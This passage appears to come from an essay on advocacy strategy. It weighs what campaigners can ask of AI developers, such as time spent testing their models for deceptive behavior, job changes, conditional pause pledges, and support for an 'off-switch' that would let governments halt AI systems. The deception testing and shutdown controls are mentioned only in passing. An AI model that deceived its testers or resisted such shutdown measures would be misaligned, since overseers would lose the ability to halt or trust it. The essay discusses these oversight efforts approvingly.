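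A request for time suits developers who are curious but not convinced. For example, a researcher could be asked to spend two days testing one of her own models for deceptive behavior, which would give her a result she can evaluate herself. She may agree even if she is absorbed in capability work, since the task is part of her work. If 20 developers in 100 gave one day a month, they would contribute 240 days a year, about as much as one full-time researcher. If three changed jobs, they would contribute as much as three full-time researchers. On these made-up figures, asking developers to change jobs looks better, but only if there are jobs for those three and if asking doesn't make the other 97 avoid the next conversation.

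Asking a developer to change jobs makes sense when she already believes the safety argument and the campaigner can name an opening, a salary and a person to call. Otherwise, the request mostly makes her feel guilty.

Asking one developer to stop has little effect on the pace of AI, as the earlier example of the engineer and her replacement showed. A pledge that binds her only once enough people at rival companies have joined is a better request, because she risks much less by agreeing. However, Transformer argues that protests for hedged demands, such as asking chief executives to commit to a pause if everyone else pauses, can rally only so many people. Since a developer or a company may agree only to a conditional request, campaigners may need a separate, unconditional demand for protests.

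Asking a careful team to delay can backfire if careless rivals are close behind, so a campaigner should first find out how close they are.

An organization can start with a small request while being open about a larger one. MIRI says it wants a worldwide shutdown, and meanwhile asks governments and companies to prepare an "off-switch", meaning the rules and technical controls that would let them halt dangerous development if they decide to. In March 2026 Sobel, with ControlAI's help, proposed a similar measure, an amendment that would let a British minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency. A developer who thinks MIRI is wrong about extinction could still help build the off-switch.
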